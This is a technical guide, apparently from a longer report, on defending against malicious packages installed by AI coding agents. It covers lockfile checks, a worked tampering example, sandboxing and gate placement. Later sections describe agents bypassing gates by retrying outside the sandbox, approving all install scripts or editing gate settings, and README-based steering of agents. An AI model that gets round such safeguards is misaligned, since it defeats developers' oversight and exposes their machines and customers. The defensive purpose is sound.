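The lockfile lists every package the project will install, so a check before merging can compare the list before and after a proposed change. This covers the packages an agent requested, those a developer added by hand, and the dependencies of both. It also covers packages added by commands that a hook didn't inspect or by installers that didn't connect through a package firewall.

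In the study by Twist and Zhang, a quarter of the dependencies that agents added had no version in the manifest, so only the lockfile could show which release the project would use. Because each lockfile entry has an exact name and version, the merge check can apply the approved list, the waiting periods and the attestation rules to the whole dependency tree.

### Reading a lockfile change

Suppose an agent adds one line, `"table-export": "^3.2.0"`, to a project's `package.json`. The pull request contains the following change to `package-lock.json`, shown here with addresses and hashes shortened. A plus sign marks a new line and a minus sign a deleted one. The example is invented, though `ms` is a real library for converting lengths of time.

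```diff
+  "node_modules/cell-width": {
+    "version": "1.0.9",
+    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../cell-width-1.0.9.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-b81T..."
+  },
   "node_modules/ms": {
     "version": "2.1.3",
-    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../ms-2.1.3.tgz",
-    "integrity": "sha512-6Flz..."
+    "resolved": "registry.npmgs.org/.../ms-2.1.3.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-9dRw..."
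   },
+  "node_modules/table-export": {
+    "version": "3.2.4",
+    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../table-export-3.2.4.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-Qm7x...",
+    "dependencies": {
+      "cell-width": "^1.0.0",
+      "zip-native": "^2.1.0"
+    }
+  },
+  "node_modules/zip-native": {
+    "version": "2.1.0",
+    "resolved": "registry.npmjs.org/.../zip-native-2.1.0.tgz",
+    "integrity": "sha512-Zk4p...",
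+    "hasInstallScript": true
+  }
```

- The `node_modules/` line gives the folder for each package, which normally ends in the package's name. Three packages are new, although the manifest gained only one line.
- `version` is the exact release. The manifest accepts any version 3 from 3.2.0 upwards, and npm picked 3.2.4.
- `resolved` shows that the three new packages come from npm's own registry, and `integrity` gives the hash of each file.
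- `dependencies` shows why the other two packages are there: `table-export` needs them.
- `hasInstallScript` shows that `zip-native` runs code during installation.

The change to `ms` is unrelated to the new line in the manifest. Its version is the same, but its hash is different and its address now contains `npmgs` instead of `npmjs`, so anyone who installs the project will download `ms` from a server that doesn't belong to npm.

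### How an attacker tampers with a lockfile

Liran Tal demonstrated this attack in Snyk's *Why npm lockfiles can be a security blindspot for injecting malicious modules* (2019). He opened a pull request that added well-known, harmless packages. He also replaced the source of `ms` version 2.1.1 with his own GitHub repository, among about 500 changed lines in the lockfile. His copy ran a harmless script when installed. He suggested that using the `npmgs` address would make the attack harder to spot.

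An agent can accidentally produce a similar entry. If it follows a README's instruction to install from an attacker's server, the lockfile will normally record that server's address. Bagmar and Saraf found that agents also install packages from untrusted sources through npm and through Cargo, Rust's package manager, where nearly every model did so.

The attacker has to change the hash along with the address, or the installer will reject the file. The entry is then internally consistent, so a checker has to compare it with something outside the lockfile. The simplest choice is the hash the official registry publishes for the same version.

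Some developers make a similar comparison by hand. Gamage, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 developers for *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers*. Two of them, both Rust developers, regenerate the lockfile themselves when a pull request changes it, and investigate if their result differs from the contributor's. This can cause false alarms when a new version has come out in the meantime. Comparing hashes for the same version avoids this problem.

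An attacker can also exploit differences in how programs read a lockfile. *A Review of Attacks Against Language-Based Package Managers* (2023) explains that when a Yarn lockfile contains the same field twice in one entry, Yarn uses the last value. A checker that used the first value could approve one address while Yarn downloaded the package from another.

### Which changes to refuse

A program can apply these rules to the difference between the old lockfile and the new one:

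| Change | Possible innocent reason | What the gate should do |
|---|---|---|
| New package name | The task needs it | Ask a person, or refuse if the company has an approved list and the name isn't on it |
| New version of a known package | Ordinary update | Apply the cooldown and attestation rules |
| Download host that nobody has approved | The company moved to a new registry | Refuse |
| Different hash for the same version | npm replaced an old type of hash with a newer one | Refuse unless the new hash matches the registry's |
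| New install script | The package compiles code | Ask a person |
| Source outside a registry, such as a Git repository or web address | The project needs an unreleased fix | Refuse unless someone has approved that exact source |
| Changed lockfile, unchanged manifest | Update within the permitted range | Ask a person |
| Missing hash or repeated field | Old lockfile or faulty merge | Refuse |

The refused changes are rare in ordinary work, and a program can recognise them with near certainty. New package names and install scripts are common and usually harmless, so refusing them all would block too many harmless changes. In the example, the gate would refuse the pull request because of `ms`. After the agent corrected that entry, a person would still have to decide whether to allow the three new packages and the install script.

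The rule on outside sources would have caught PhantomRaven's packages, which listed a dependency at the attacker's own web address. However, an attacker could get around the rule on hosts by changing the registry in the project's `.npmrc` file. According to npm, `registry.npmjs.org` in a lockfile stands for whichever registry the user has configured, so the address in the lockfile could stay the same. The gate should treat any change to the registry setting as a change of source.

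A changed lockfile with an unchanged manifest will probably cause the most unnecessary reviews. One npm developer told Gamage and colleagues that people usually fix cache problems by deleting the lockfile and reinstalling everything. This can change the versions of many unrelated packages. If an agent reinstalls everything this way, the gate can send it an instruction to restore the old lockfile and change only what the task needs.

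### Frozen installation

A merge check is useful only if later installations follow the lockfile it approved. An ordinary `npm install` doesn't guarantee this, because npm rewrites the lockfile if it conflicts with the manifest. A frozen installation, which npm provides as `npm ci`, uses exactly the recorded versions and stops with an error if the two files don't match. `npm ci` requires an existing lockfile and cannot add individual packages.

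Gamage and colleagues compared seven package managers in versions from around the start of 2025:

| Package manager | When the manifest and lockfile disagree | How to freeze the installation |
|---|---|---|
| npm | Rewrites the lockfile | `npm ci` |
| pnpm | Rewrites the lockfile | `--frozen-lockfile` |
| Cargo | Rewrites the lockfile | `--locked` or `--frozen` |
| Pipenv | Rewrites the lockfile | `--deploy` or `pipenv sync` |
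| Poetry | Stops with an error | Default |
| Gradle | Stops with an error | Default, once the project has a lockfile |
| Go | Stops if a hash doesn't match | Default |

An agent whose task needs no new package can set up the project with a frozen installation. This protects it against compromised releases that appeared after the last lockfile update. If an attacker publishes a malicious version of LiteLLM, the agent still installs the version already in the lockfile.

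Frozen installation does not protect against a bad entry already in the lockfile. `npm ci` would install the fake `ms` from the example because its version fits the manifest and the file matches the altered hash. A company can apply some of the rules on sources and install scripts again at installation, using `npm ci` settings such as `allow-git`, `allow-remote` and `allow-scripts`.

### lockfile-lint and GitHub's dependency review

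After his demonstration, Tal built *lockfile-lint*, a free tool that checks npm and Yarn lockfiles. A team can configure it to accept only certain hosts, require encrypted connections, check that each address matches the package's name, and require strong hashes. It checks the whole file but doesn't compare it with the previous version, so it can't identify new packages or changed hashes.

The tool itself can have flaws. GitLab's advisory database describes one in the tool's name check, CVE-2025-4759, that let an attacker install a different npm package by extending the package name.

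GitHub's *About dependency review* describes a check that compares two versions of a project and reports an error if a pull request adds a package with a known vulnerability. Teams can set how severe the vulnerability must be, restrict licences and ban particular packages. The check blocks a merge only if the repository's owner has made it compulsory.

An agent's pull request could loosen the settings for GitHub's check if they are stored in the project itself. Teams can instead keep the settings file in another repository, which is safer if the agent can't write to it.

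The two tools would give different results for the example:

| Change in the example | lockfile-lint, only npm's host allowed | GitHub's dependency review |
|---|---|---|
| `ms` from the lookalike host | Refuses | Probably accepts, because the name and version are unchanged |
| Three new packages from npm | Accepts | Accepts unless one has a published vulnerability |
| New install script | Accepts | Accepts |

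Neither tool would block a package that an attacker had registered on npm that morning under a hallucinated name, because the host would be correct and nobody would have published a warning yet. A company therefore also needs to check new package names, which it could do with the approved list or the package-age rule.

### What agents' pull requests contain

GitHub's check is better suited to catching versions with known vulnerabilities, a more ordinary problem. For the comparison of agents and people cited earlier, Singla and colleagues analysed 117,062 dependency changes in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*. Agents chose a vulnerable version in 924 of 37,574 additions and updates (2.46%), and people did so in 659 of 40,110 (1.64%).

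A safe version already existed for 87% of the vulnerable choices that agents made, and a merge check could have identified it. But for 36.8% of the agents' choices, compared with 12.9% of people's, the fix required a new major version, which can break existing code.

The comparison between agents and people is weak because people made about 9.6 dependency changes per pull request and agents about 1.6, and the researchers don't know whether the two groups had similar tasks. The vulnerabilities that people introduced were more often critical (23.3% versus 12.0% for agents). But people's changes fixed 1,975 vulnerable dependencies, three times as many as they introduced, while agents' changes fixed 826 and introduced 924.

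These figures come from manifests, so they leave out vulnerable transitive packages, which a lockfile check would find. They also cover only known vulnerabilities and don't show how often agents add malicious packages.

The study also suggests that reviewers would have far more work than the earlier estimate implied. Its figures imply about 24,000 new dependencies in 33,596 agent pull requests, whereas Twist and Zhang found only 2,128 in 26,760 pull requests from the same dataset. They covered fewer languages, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. They may have undercounted, since they found new dependencies in only nine of 7,480 JavaScript or TypeScript pull requests. At the higher rate, the earlier estimate of 210 packages to review per 1,000 pull requests becomes about 1,900, though many would be repeats.

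Agents could reduce this work by adding fewer packages. Singla and colleagues propose a test of this called DepDec-Bench, with four kinds of task:

- The project already has a suitable package, and the agent should use it.
- The project needs a new package, and the agent should choose an approved one.
- A new package is possible but unnecessary, and the agent should do without it.
- The task requires a version change, and the agent should avoid vulnerable or banned versions.

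A DepDec-Bench task might require an agent to repair date parsing in a project that already includes the `dateutil` library. The agent fails if it adds another date package or writes its own parser, even if all the tests pass. Each task comes in two forms, one that states the rules in the prompt and one that leaves them out. Comparing results on the two forms would show whether an agent chooses well by itself or only follows instructions. DepDec-Bench is still a proposal, and its designers have not published results for any model.

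### When the package has already run

The main objection to a merge check is that it comes too late to protect the agent's own machine. The agent has usually installed the package and run tests before it opens the pull request, so a malicious package could already have stolen passwords by the time the check runs.

The project can reduce this delay by running the same check before installation:

1. The agent adds the package to the manifest and runs `npm install --package-lock-only`, which updates the lockfile without installing the packages.
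2. The checker compares the new lockfile with the old one.
3. If the change passes, the agent runs `npm ci`.
4. The merge check repeats the comparison when the agent opens the pull request.

This order works only if the agent follows it, and an agent with a shell could run `npm install` instead. It is also less reliable in Python, where completing the lockfile may run a package's build code.

The project's build servers should also check the lockfile first, without installing anything, and start the tests only if the check passes. Many projects install and test every pull request automatically, and Bagmar and Saraf warn that these systems can run changed dependencies before anybody has looked at them.

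Even if the agent's machine is already infected, the merge check can keep the package away from other developers' machines, the servers that build and publish the software, and customers. A refusal can also alert the team that a bad package has already run on the agent's machine, so they can replace its passwords. The team gets no alert if the agent tried the package and removed it before the pull request, because the final lockfile won't list it.

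### Reviewers and long generated files

A second objection is that people don't read lockfiles. Gamage and colleagues interviewed 15 developers, none of whom paid attention to the hashes. All five who worked with npm or pnpm found lockfiles too long and hard to read. The sample is small, but Snyk points out that GitHub hides long changes until the reviewer expands them, which also discourages reading.

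Attackers exploit this. *DevPhish* (2024), a study of how attackers deceive developers, describes large pull requests with automatically generated parts that distract reviewers from malicious code. It also cites the attack on the Agama cryptocurrency wallet, in which a pull request added a malicious dependency called `electron-native-notify`.

This is a good reason to have a program read the lockfile and show the reviewer only what needs a person's decision. For the corrected example, the reviewer would see the one requested package (`table-export`), the two packages it brings in, and a note that `zip-native` has an install script. The reviewer could judge these in a few minutes without opening the lockfile.

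A short list of new packages doesn't help if a package is harmless when it is added. In the event-stream attack, the attacker gained the maintainers' trust and persuaded them to add a package called `flatmap-stream`, which became malicious only later. A reviewer could have examined the new package carefully and found nothing wrong. The malicious release would then have looked like an ordinary update to a known package, and only the cooldown or a content scanner might have stopped it.

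### Packages missing from the lockfile

Some packages never appear in a lockfile. A skill file can tell an agent to run `npx react-codeshift`, and a Dockerfile can contain a `pip install` command. A merge check should also search the other changed files for commands that install or download packages.

Some projects have no lockfile. Gamage and colleagues found lockfiles in 81.4% of 4,859 active GitHub projects, but the share ranged from 99.7% for Go to 0.9% for Gradle. Gradle's lockfile contains no hashes. The pnpm, Poetry and Pipenv lockfiles don't give a direct download link for each package, so a checker has to get the download source from the project's settings.

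Even a complete lockfile in a library protects only the people who work on that library. When another project installs the library, the package manager ignores the lockfile and chooses dependency versions again. Four of the six interviewed developers who didn't commit a lockfile gave this as their main reason.

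## Limiting the damage when a bad package is installed

A merge check may find a bad package only after the package's code has run on the agent's machine. Containment limits what that code can do by keeping passwords, other projects and most of the network out of its reach. Unlike a gate, containment doesn't distinguish good packages from bad ones.

### The case for containment first

Every gate described so far lets some malware through. An attacker can wait out a cooldown, publish through a hijacked build system with a valid attestation, or disguise the code to get past a scanner. People who put containment first conclude that some agent will eventually install malware, so the company should keep anything worth stealing where the malware can't reach it.

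A gate has to judge every package correctly, whereas a company can set up one isolated environment and use it for all of them. Isolation also protects against bad code that never passes through a package manager, such as the false repositories in the HalluSquatting tests. It helps no matter how well the attacker disguised the package. For example, `torchtriton` stole SSH keys, which it could not have done on a machine that had none.

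The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, similarly argues in *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) that fixed controls on an agent's environment can determine how much damage follows when something goes wrong. A prompt injection does little in a tight sandbox (an environment with restricted access to files and the network) but could leak data if the agent can read the whole disk and its stored passwords. The same applies to a malicious package, because it runs with the same access as the agent's commands.

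### Install scripts off by default

The cheapest measure is to stop packages from running code during installation. Most JavaScript package managers now do this by default:

| Tool | Default for dependencies' install scripts | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| npm 12 | Skips them and lists the affected packages | `allowScripts` |
| npm 11 | Runs them | `--ignore-scripts` |
| pnpm | Blocks them and reports a failed installation | `allowBuilds` |
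| Bun | Skips them | `trustedDependencies` |
| Yarn | Version 1 runs them; later versions follow the setting | `enableScripts` |
| pip | Has no install scripts, but runs the build code of source packages | `--only-binary :all:` |

Teams on Yarn 2 or later can set `enableScripts` to `false` to make sure scripts don't run. Yarn 1 ignores that setting, so teams still using it have to install with `--ignore-scripts`. With pip, the `--only-binary` option rejects source packages and accepts only wheels, which are prebuilt and need no build code.

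npm 12 also blocks less obvious routes. According to GitHub's *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12* (2026), npm used to compile a package automatically if it contained a file called `binding.gyp`, even if the package declared no script. A dependency from a Git repository could also replace the Git program with one of its own, even with scripts turned off. npm 12 therefore refuses Git dependencies and packages from arbitrary web addresses unless the user allows them.

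npm and pnpm differ in which versions of a package an install-script approval covers. By default, npm records the exact version approved, so a compromised later release can't run its install script without a new approval. In pnpm, an entry such as `esbuild: true` approves every future version, although pnpm's *Build Settings* explains that a project can list exact versions instead.

### What breaks without install scripts

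Some packages don't work until their install scripts have run. ApostropheCMS's *npm v12 and install scripts (allowScripts)* gives the example of `sharp`, an image-processing library. npm skips a blocked script and finishes the installation, so the error may appear only when the program tries to use the missing part. pnpm stops earlier, which makes the cause easier to find.

Every machine that installs the project also needs the approved list. Classmethod's *4 Pitfalls I Hit When Upgrading from pnpm v10 to v11* describes a Docker build that failed because the developer hadn't copied `pnpm-workspace.yaml`, which contains the approvals, into the container.

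An agent that encounters such an error may try to fix it by running `npm install-scripts approve --all`, which approves every pending script. The merge check should therefore show reviewers any changes to these approvals, as it does with new install scripts.

### Malicious code that runs on import

Turning off install scripts doesn't stop malicious code that runs on import, such as the code in `torchtriton`. An attacker can usually move code from an install script into the package's main file.

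An installed Python package can run code even if nothing imports it. A wheel can install a file ending in `.pth`, and Python executes certain lines in such files each time it starts. A team that accepts only wheels is still exposed as soon as the agent runs any Python program in the environment where the package is installed.

Blocking install scripts still has some value, because a transitive dependency that the program never loads may never run, and a scanner can examine the files before the tests start. Blocking them doesn't protect against `npx react-codeshift`, because that command runs the package itself.

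### Download first, run later

A stronger arrangement never gives a package's code network access:

1. Download the packages in the lockfile, with the network on and install scripts off.
2. Disconnect the network and remove any password used for the download.
3. Run the approved install scripts, then build and test the project.
4. If the task needs another package, start again on a clean machine.

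A private registry may require a token in step 1, but no package can read it because no package code has run yet. Step 4 needs a clean machine because malware from step 3 could still be running when the network comes back. The main drawback is that some install scripts fail in step 3 because they need the network to download a ready-made program.

OpenAI's cloud version of Codex also has two phases but divides the work differently. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that setup has access to the network and any secrets the team has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and the agent works offline by default. A malicious package that first runs during the agent's tests therefore can't access the secrets or, by default, the network, but one whose install script runs during setup can access both. Teams should keep install scripts off during setup, or leave out any secret that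 setup doesn't need.

### Credentials that are worth less to a thief

An agent started from a developer's terminal normally inherits the developer's access, including SSH keys, cloud passwords and publishing tokens. An agent that only fixes code needs none of these. If a task needs a credential, the company can limit what the credential allows and how long it lasts.

Even a short-lived token can be stolen and used before it expires. The attack Akeyless described took 22 minutes, so a token that expired after an hour would have lasted long enough. Limiting what the token can do is safer. GitHub expects that, from around January 2027, npm tokens that skip two-factor authentication will be unable to publish directly. A thief could still use one to read private packages or stage a release, but a person would have to approve the release before it became public.

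Claude Code can also hide a credential from the commands that use it. Anthropic calls this masking:

1. The command sees a placeholder instead of the real token.
2. The command sends a request that contains the placeholder.
3. A proxy outside the sandbox replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only for hosts that the user has allowed.

Masking the token prevents malware from stealing it, but malware can still use it through the proxy while the sandbox is running. If the token can write to all of a developer's GitHub repositories, a malicious package could change them. A masked token therefore still needs narrow permissions.

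### What coding agents isolate by default

The makers of the main coding agents all offer some isolation, but their defaults differ. The table follows their documentation from 2026:

| Agent | Isolation | On by default? | Default network access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, local | Sandbox around shell commands | No | Once on, asks before each new host |
| Codex CLI | Sandbox around commands | Yes | None |
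| Cursor, local | Sandbox around most shell commands | Yes, in the recommended mode | A long list of package and code hosts |
| Copilot CLI | Local sandbox, in public preview | No | Depends on settings |
| Codex cloud | Container run by OpenAI | Yes | During setup only |
| Copilot cloud agent | Temporary machine with a firewall | Yes | Package registries and other listed hosts |
| Claude Code, cloud | Virtual machine run by Anthropic | Yes | A default list of hosts |

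Turning on a local sandbox doesn't necessarily protect passwords. Claude Code's sandbox restricts where commands can write, but by default they can read almost the whole computer, including credential files. Users have to list the files and environment variables they want protected. Cursor's *Run Modes* describes the same default for reading and a stricter option available since October 2026.

The network rules then have to stop the malware from sending out what it has read. Cursor's default list of allowed hosts includes `github.com` and several cloud storage services, where an attacker can open an account and receive stolen files. Anthropic warns that allowing `github.com` creates this risk. If the user turns off permission prompts, Claude Code allows connections to any new host unless the user has set a strict list.

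Claude Code's local sandbox doesn't cover hooks or local MCP servers (separate programs that give the agent extra tools). A developer who starts such a server from a malicious npm package gives that package full access to the machine. Similarly, GitHub says Copilot's cloud firewall doesn't cover MCP servers or the setup steps, where a team may well install its dependencies.

Putting the whole agent in a container or virtual machine closes most of these gaps. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* recommends this for agents that work without permission prompts. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, a proxy also keeps the user's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and gives the agent a more limited credential.

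Using a new machine for each task keeps malware from carrying over to the next task, but only if the company deletes the old machine. GitHub offers temporary cloud machines for Copilot CLI. According to GitHub's *About cloud and local sandboxes*, stopping a session saves a snapshot, and only deleting the session removes that snapshot. A developer who resumes a stopped session could therefore bring the malware back.

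### A merged package leaves the sandbox

Containment alone does not make it safe for agents to install any package, because the code they write is meant to run somewhere else. Suppose an agent adds a malicious package for exporting tables. In the sandbox, the package has no access to passwords or the network, so it does no harm and the tests pass. Once somebody merges the change, the package runs on a production server that has, and needs, the password to the customer database.

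Malware can wait to act until it runs outside a sandbox. Cursor sets an environment variable called `CURSOR_SANDBOX` on macOS and Linux so that scripts can tell when they are running in its sandbox. A malicious package can check the same variable and stay inactive, so a clean test run in the sandbox is weak evidence that a package is safe.

A package can also get out of the sandbox before the merge. Docker's *Default security posture* explains that Docker's sandboxes block outbound web traffic unless a rule allows it, but let the agent change the developer's project folder directly. If the developer then runs the project outside the sandbox, any malicious package in that folder runs with the developer's own access. Malware in the sandbox could also edit the project's source code, and removing the package later would not undo those edits.

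A person must approve the Copilot cloud agent's code before it moves from the sandbox to the main branch. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* says that the agent can push only to its own branches and that the person who requested the work can't approve the resulting pull request. The approver still needs a way to recognise a bad package, which the gates are meant to provide.

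A company can restrict its production servers too, for example by letting a service contact only the systems it needs. But a payment service must read payment data, so malware inside it can read it too.

### What gates leave exposed

Containment is necessary even with good gates, because small error rates add up for gates just as they do for models. If agents request ten malicious packages in a year and the gates independently stop 95% of them, the chance that at least one gets through is about 40%. Gates are also weakest against packages that turn malicious after somebody approves them, as in the event-stream attack. They also don't cover other ways an agent can run hostile code, such as downloading a script from a web page.

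Containment also supports the gates themselves, because network rules can stop an agent from installing packages by another route.

### Where to spend the effort first

Few people on either side would do without the other measure. The Frontier Model Forum recommends several layers of defence and acknowledges that tighter restrictions make agents less useful. The two sides disagree on what to build first, and the answer depends largely on where a bad package would do the most harm. The expected loss is roughly:

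L = n × m × (A + s × P)

Here n is the number of malicious packages that agents request, m is the share that the gates miss, A is the damage on the agent's machine, s is the share of the missed packages that reach production, and P is the damage there. A gate reduces both kinds of damage by lowering m, while a sandbox around the agent lowers only A.

The following table uses invented numbers, with n = 10, A = 200 and P = 1,000. The gates stop 90% of malicious packages, and the sandbox prevents 95% of the damage on the agent's machine.

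| Measures | Prototypes that never ship (s = 0) | Code that ships (s = 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Gates only | 200 | 400 |
| Sandbox only | 100 | 2,100 |
| Both | 10 | 210 |

The sandbox is more useful than the gates for prototypes, but not for code that ships. Supporters of containment can object that the 90% won't last, because attackers will choose packages that pass the gates. Supporters of gates can reply that a sandbox around the agent doesn't protect the customers who run the finished product.

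The best next step also depends on the existing setup. A developer who runs an agent on a laptop full of passwords can remove the most valuable ones in an afternoon, without deciding whether any package is safe. A company whose agents already work on temporary machines without passwords would gain little from further isolation and would do better to check what those agents are about to merge.

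## Where a gate must sit when the agent has a shell

A gate can stop a package only if the request for it passes through the gate. An agent with a shell can run any program its user account can run, including other installers, download tools and scripts it has just written. It can also edit any file the account can edit, which on a developer's laptop often includes the gate's settings. Whether the agent can bypass a rule therefore depends on where the rule runs.

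Computer security has faced this problem since the early 1970s, when shared computers had to protect secret files from users who wrote their own programs. One proposed answer was a reference monitor, a component that checks every access a program attempts against what its user may do. A reference monitor must meet three conditions, which also apply to a package gate:

- Always invoked: every route by which outside code arrives leads through the gate.
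- Tamper-proof: neither the agent nor any package it runs can change the gate or its settings.
- Small enough to verify: people can read the whole gate and test that it does what they intended.

### Instructions and command rules

An instruction in the prompt, such as "use only approved packages", meets none of these conditions. The model may ignore it, anyone whose text the model reads can argue against it, and nobody can determine in advance when the model will follow it. Anthropic makes the same distinction for Claude Code, where instructions shape what the model tries to do but only the harness's permission rules and hooks determine what it is allowed to do.

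Permission rules list commands that the harness should refuse, ask about or allow. Claude Code checks bans first, so allowing a specific command can't override a broader ban. It also splits compound commands and checks each part against the bans. But the rules only compare text. Anthropic warns that a ban covers the form of a command that the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program". The ban may not match if the agent runs the same installer in another form or through a script.

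Permission rules can also be hard to verify. For *Scanning the Harness*, Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues (2026) scanned the agent configuration in 2,660 public GitHub projects. Their scanner at first treated one kind of Claude Code permission as much broader than it is, and a separate program they had written to check the scanner made the same mistake. Correcting the mistake removed 62 findings. After the correction, 67 projects (2.5%) still had settings that let the agent run a shell, an interpreter or a similar program with almost no restriction. Banning particular install commands does little in such a project, because the permitted program can start an installer itself. The study examined only configuration files, so it doesn't show how many agents ever used these permissions.

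### Hooks in the harness

A hook receives the full command and can apply its own logic, such as looking up a package's age. In Claude Code, a hook's refusal takes effect before the permission rules, and a hook's approval can't override a ban. Anthropic explains that if a hook finishes without a decision, the command goes through the normal permission rules. An install command that those rules allow will run, so a hook that can't reach the registry must refuse explicitly.

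A hook inspects only calls to the tools it is attached to. Anthropic's example hook stops the agent from editing `package-lock.json`, but a package manager run in the shell can still rewrite that file without using the editing tool. Likewise, a hook attached only to the Bash tool doesn't receive commands the agent sends through PowerShell or an MCP server.

A developer can change hooks in their own settings, and a project can add its own. A company can prevent this with managed settings, which an administrator installs and which override user and project settings. According to Armadillo, which publishes third-party notes on Claude Code, administrators can allow only their own hooks, and users can't switch those off. Extensions called mods can answer permission checks. By default, a mod can approve a command that a hook blocked only if the machine has no managed settings and the session doesn't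 use a company login.

### What Bagmar and Saraf's hook checks

None of the four harnesses that Bagmar and Saraf tested checked packages automatically before installation. They therefore wrote a hook for Claude Code, about 400 lines of Python, that makes seven checks on each `pip install` command:

- Name: whether it differs from a popular package's name by one letter, two swapped letters or only a separator.
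- Existence: whether PyPI has the package.
- Package age: whether the first release is less than 30 days old.
- Source: whether the command adds a server outside PyPI and its test site, or turns off the check of a server's identity.
- Requirements files: whether a file that the command refers to adds a server or asks for a vulnerable version.
- Configuration: whether the command points pip to a different settings file.
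- Known vulnerabilities: whether the OSV database lists a flaw in the requested version that a later version fixes.

If any check fails, the hook blocks the command and returns the reasons. It caught 10 of the 11 test scenarios, missing only the error message that recommended `data-utils`. Opus 4.8 in Claude Code also caught 10, but missed the vulnerable versions instead, so together the hook and the model caught all 11.

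One of those ten is doubtful. In that scenario, the README tells the agent to set up the project with a build tool, which points pip to an attacker's settings file. Six of the nine combinations of harness and model caught this in at most one of ten runs, so a reliable check would be valuable. But the hook, as Bagmar and Saraf outline it, lets through every command that isn't a `pip install`. It would detect the changed setting if the agent wrote it into the install command, but not if the build tool applied it.

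The hook is short enough for a reviewer to find such problems. The outline also accepts any server address that contains a trusted name, but a production version should compare the exact host name. It also treats PyPI's test site as trusted, although Bagmar and Saraf recommend elsewhere that installers warn about packages from there.

Bagmar and Saraf call the hook a feasibility demonstration. Besides missing `uv sync`, it doesn't cover build code included in a project or project files that redirect a package to another source. They conclude that a production gate should check the packages the installer has resolved, not the command. Such a gate would also cover transitive dependencies, which don't appear in the command.

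### Package-manager settings

A package manager applies its settings however it is started, so they also cover installations started by a build file or script. They apply to transitive dependencies too. *ARTIFACTORY* (Mansharof, 2026), a support article about the registry server of that name, reports that recent releases of Yarn 4, like pnpm 11, wait about a day before accepting a new package version.

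The article also explains how to turn off the wait, because the wait delays a company's own new packages by a day too. In Yarn, pnpm and npm, this takes one change to a settings file, and npm also accepts an option that overrides the file for a single installation. An agent routinely edits project files and writes commands, so it could do either unless something else enforces the wait.

They are also easy to get wrong. npm counts the wait in days and pnpm in minutes. Yarn accepts a duration such as `7d`, but treats a plain number as minutes. Mansharof's example of a seven-day wait in Yarn uses the plain number 7, which means seven minutes by the article's definition.

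Each package manager reads only its own settings, so a cooldown that a company sets in npm does not apply to pip or to any installer the agent might add later.

### The registry proxy as the only route

A registry proxy runs on another machine, so the agent can't edit its rules, and it works regardless of how the install command is worded. However, it receives requests only from installers configured to use it, and the user account can usually change that setting.

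The company therefore also needs network rules that block direct connections to public registries. If the agent then changes the server setting to a public registry, the download fails.

Claude Code's sandbox can enforce such rules on the developer's machine. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands, and every script and program they start, can reach the network only through a proxy that runs outside the sandbox. Administrators can supply the list of permitted hosts and have the proxy refuse all others without asking the developer.

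The built-in proxy filters by host name and doesn't read encrypted traffic, so it can't tell a good package from a bad one on the same registry. The network rules should therefore allow traffic to the company's registry proxy, which decides whether to allow each package. A company can also replace the built-in proxy with its own, which Anthropic says can apply arbitrary rules to outgoing traffic.

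Several defaults weaken this arrangement. The following describes Claude Code's sandbox as of June 2026:

| Situation | Default | What an administrator can do |
|---|---|---|
| The sandbox can't start | Claude Code warns the user and runs commands without it | Make Claude Code refuse to start |
| A command fails because of the sandbox | The model may retry it outside the sandbox, subject to the usual approval | Turn off such retries |
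| A command needs a new host | Claude Code asks the developer | Allow only hosts on the company's list |
| A developer exempts a command from the sandbox | The command runs outside it | Nothing, because administrators can't lock this list |

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, also lets administrators set a list of permitted domains. That list replaces the developer's own, and developers can't add to it. Devin's sandbox doesn't support Windows yet, so if a company makes the sandbox compulsory, developers on Windows can't use the command-line version of Devin.

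A firewall outside the agent's machine avoids most of these problems, because no setting on the machine can change it. It is easiest to set up when the agent has its own virtual machine. On a laptop, a firewall that restricts the whole machine would also disrupt the developer's browser and other programs that need the internet.

### The merge check

A merge check runs on a server that the agent doesn't control, and it inspects changes to the project whichever tool made them.

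A merge check is tamper-proof only if the repository's owner makes it compulsory, stores its rules where the agent can't write to them, and denies the agent's account the right to skip it. A company can do this without restricting the agent's shell. The merge check is therefore the hardest gate to get around for code that will ship, but it runs too late to protect the machine the agent works on.

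### Five ways around a gate

The gaps in these gates fall into five classes, each of which needs its own control.

**Other installers.** A rule for pip doesn't cover npm, the operating system's package manager or the harness. Kapner and colleagues found that 260 of the 2,660 projects, or 24.5% of those with any MCP configuration, started an MCP server from a package without specifying its version. The harness starts these servers, so a hook on the agent's shell commands never inspects the packages. A network rule covers every installer on the machine if it also applies to the harness.

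**Sources outside the registry.** A registry proxy doesn't receive requests for code from a Git repository, a web page or a container image. The company can block the hosts of these sources and keep approved copies of what its projects need.

**Copied-in code.** An agent can copy a library's source into the project or reproduce it from memory. The agent installs nothing, so no package gate applies. Only a review of the changed code can catch a problem. The package manager also won't deliver security updates to the copy.

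An agent can change or remove a rule kept in a file it can edit. The company should therefore keep the binding version of the rule where the agent's user account can't override it: on the proxy, in managed settings or at the merge.

A package manager may reuse a file already on the machine without sending a request to the proxy. Kapner and colleagues note that npm can run cached packages this way and that Docker reuses images. A package that the company has since banned could therefore still run. Starting each task on a new machine, with a cache filled only through the proxy, prevents this.

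### Shortcuts and attacks

An agent may bypass a gate even when nobody has attacked the agent, because it treats a failed installation like any other error and looks for another way to finish the task. Claude Code has an option to retry commands outside the sandbox for this purpose. Agents also rewrite install commands for innocent reasons. In Bagmar and Saraf's dependency confusion scenario, some agents split the README's command into several. The researchers attribute this to avoiding version conflicts, not to suspicion.

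An attacker can steer an agent towards the same detour, for example with a README that says the company's registry is broken and recommends another source. In the build-tool scenario, the README stated that manual installation would fail. The agent may run the same command whether or not an attacker steered it, so the gate can't use the command to determine why the agent ran it.

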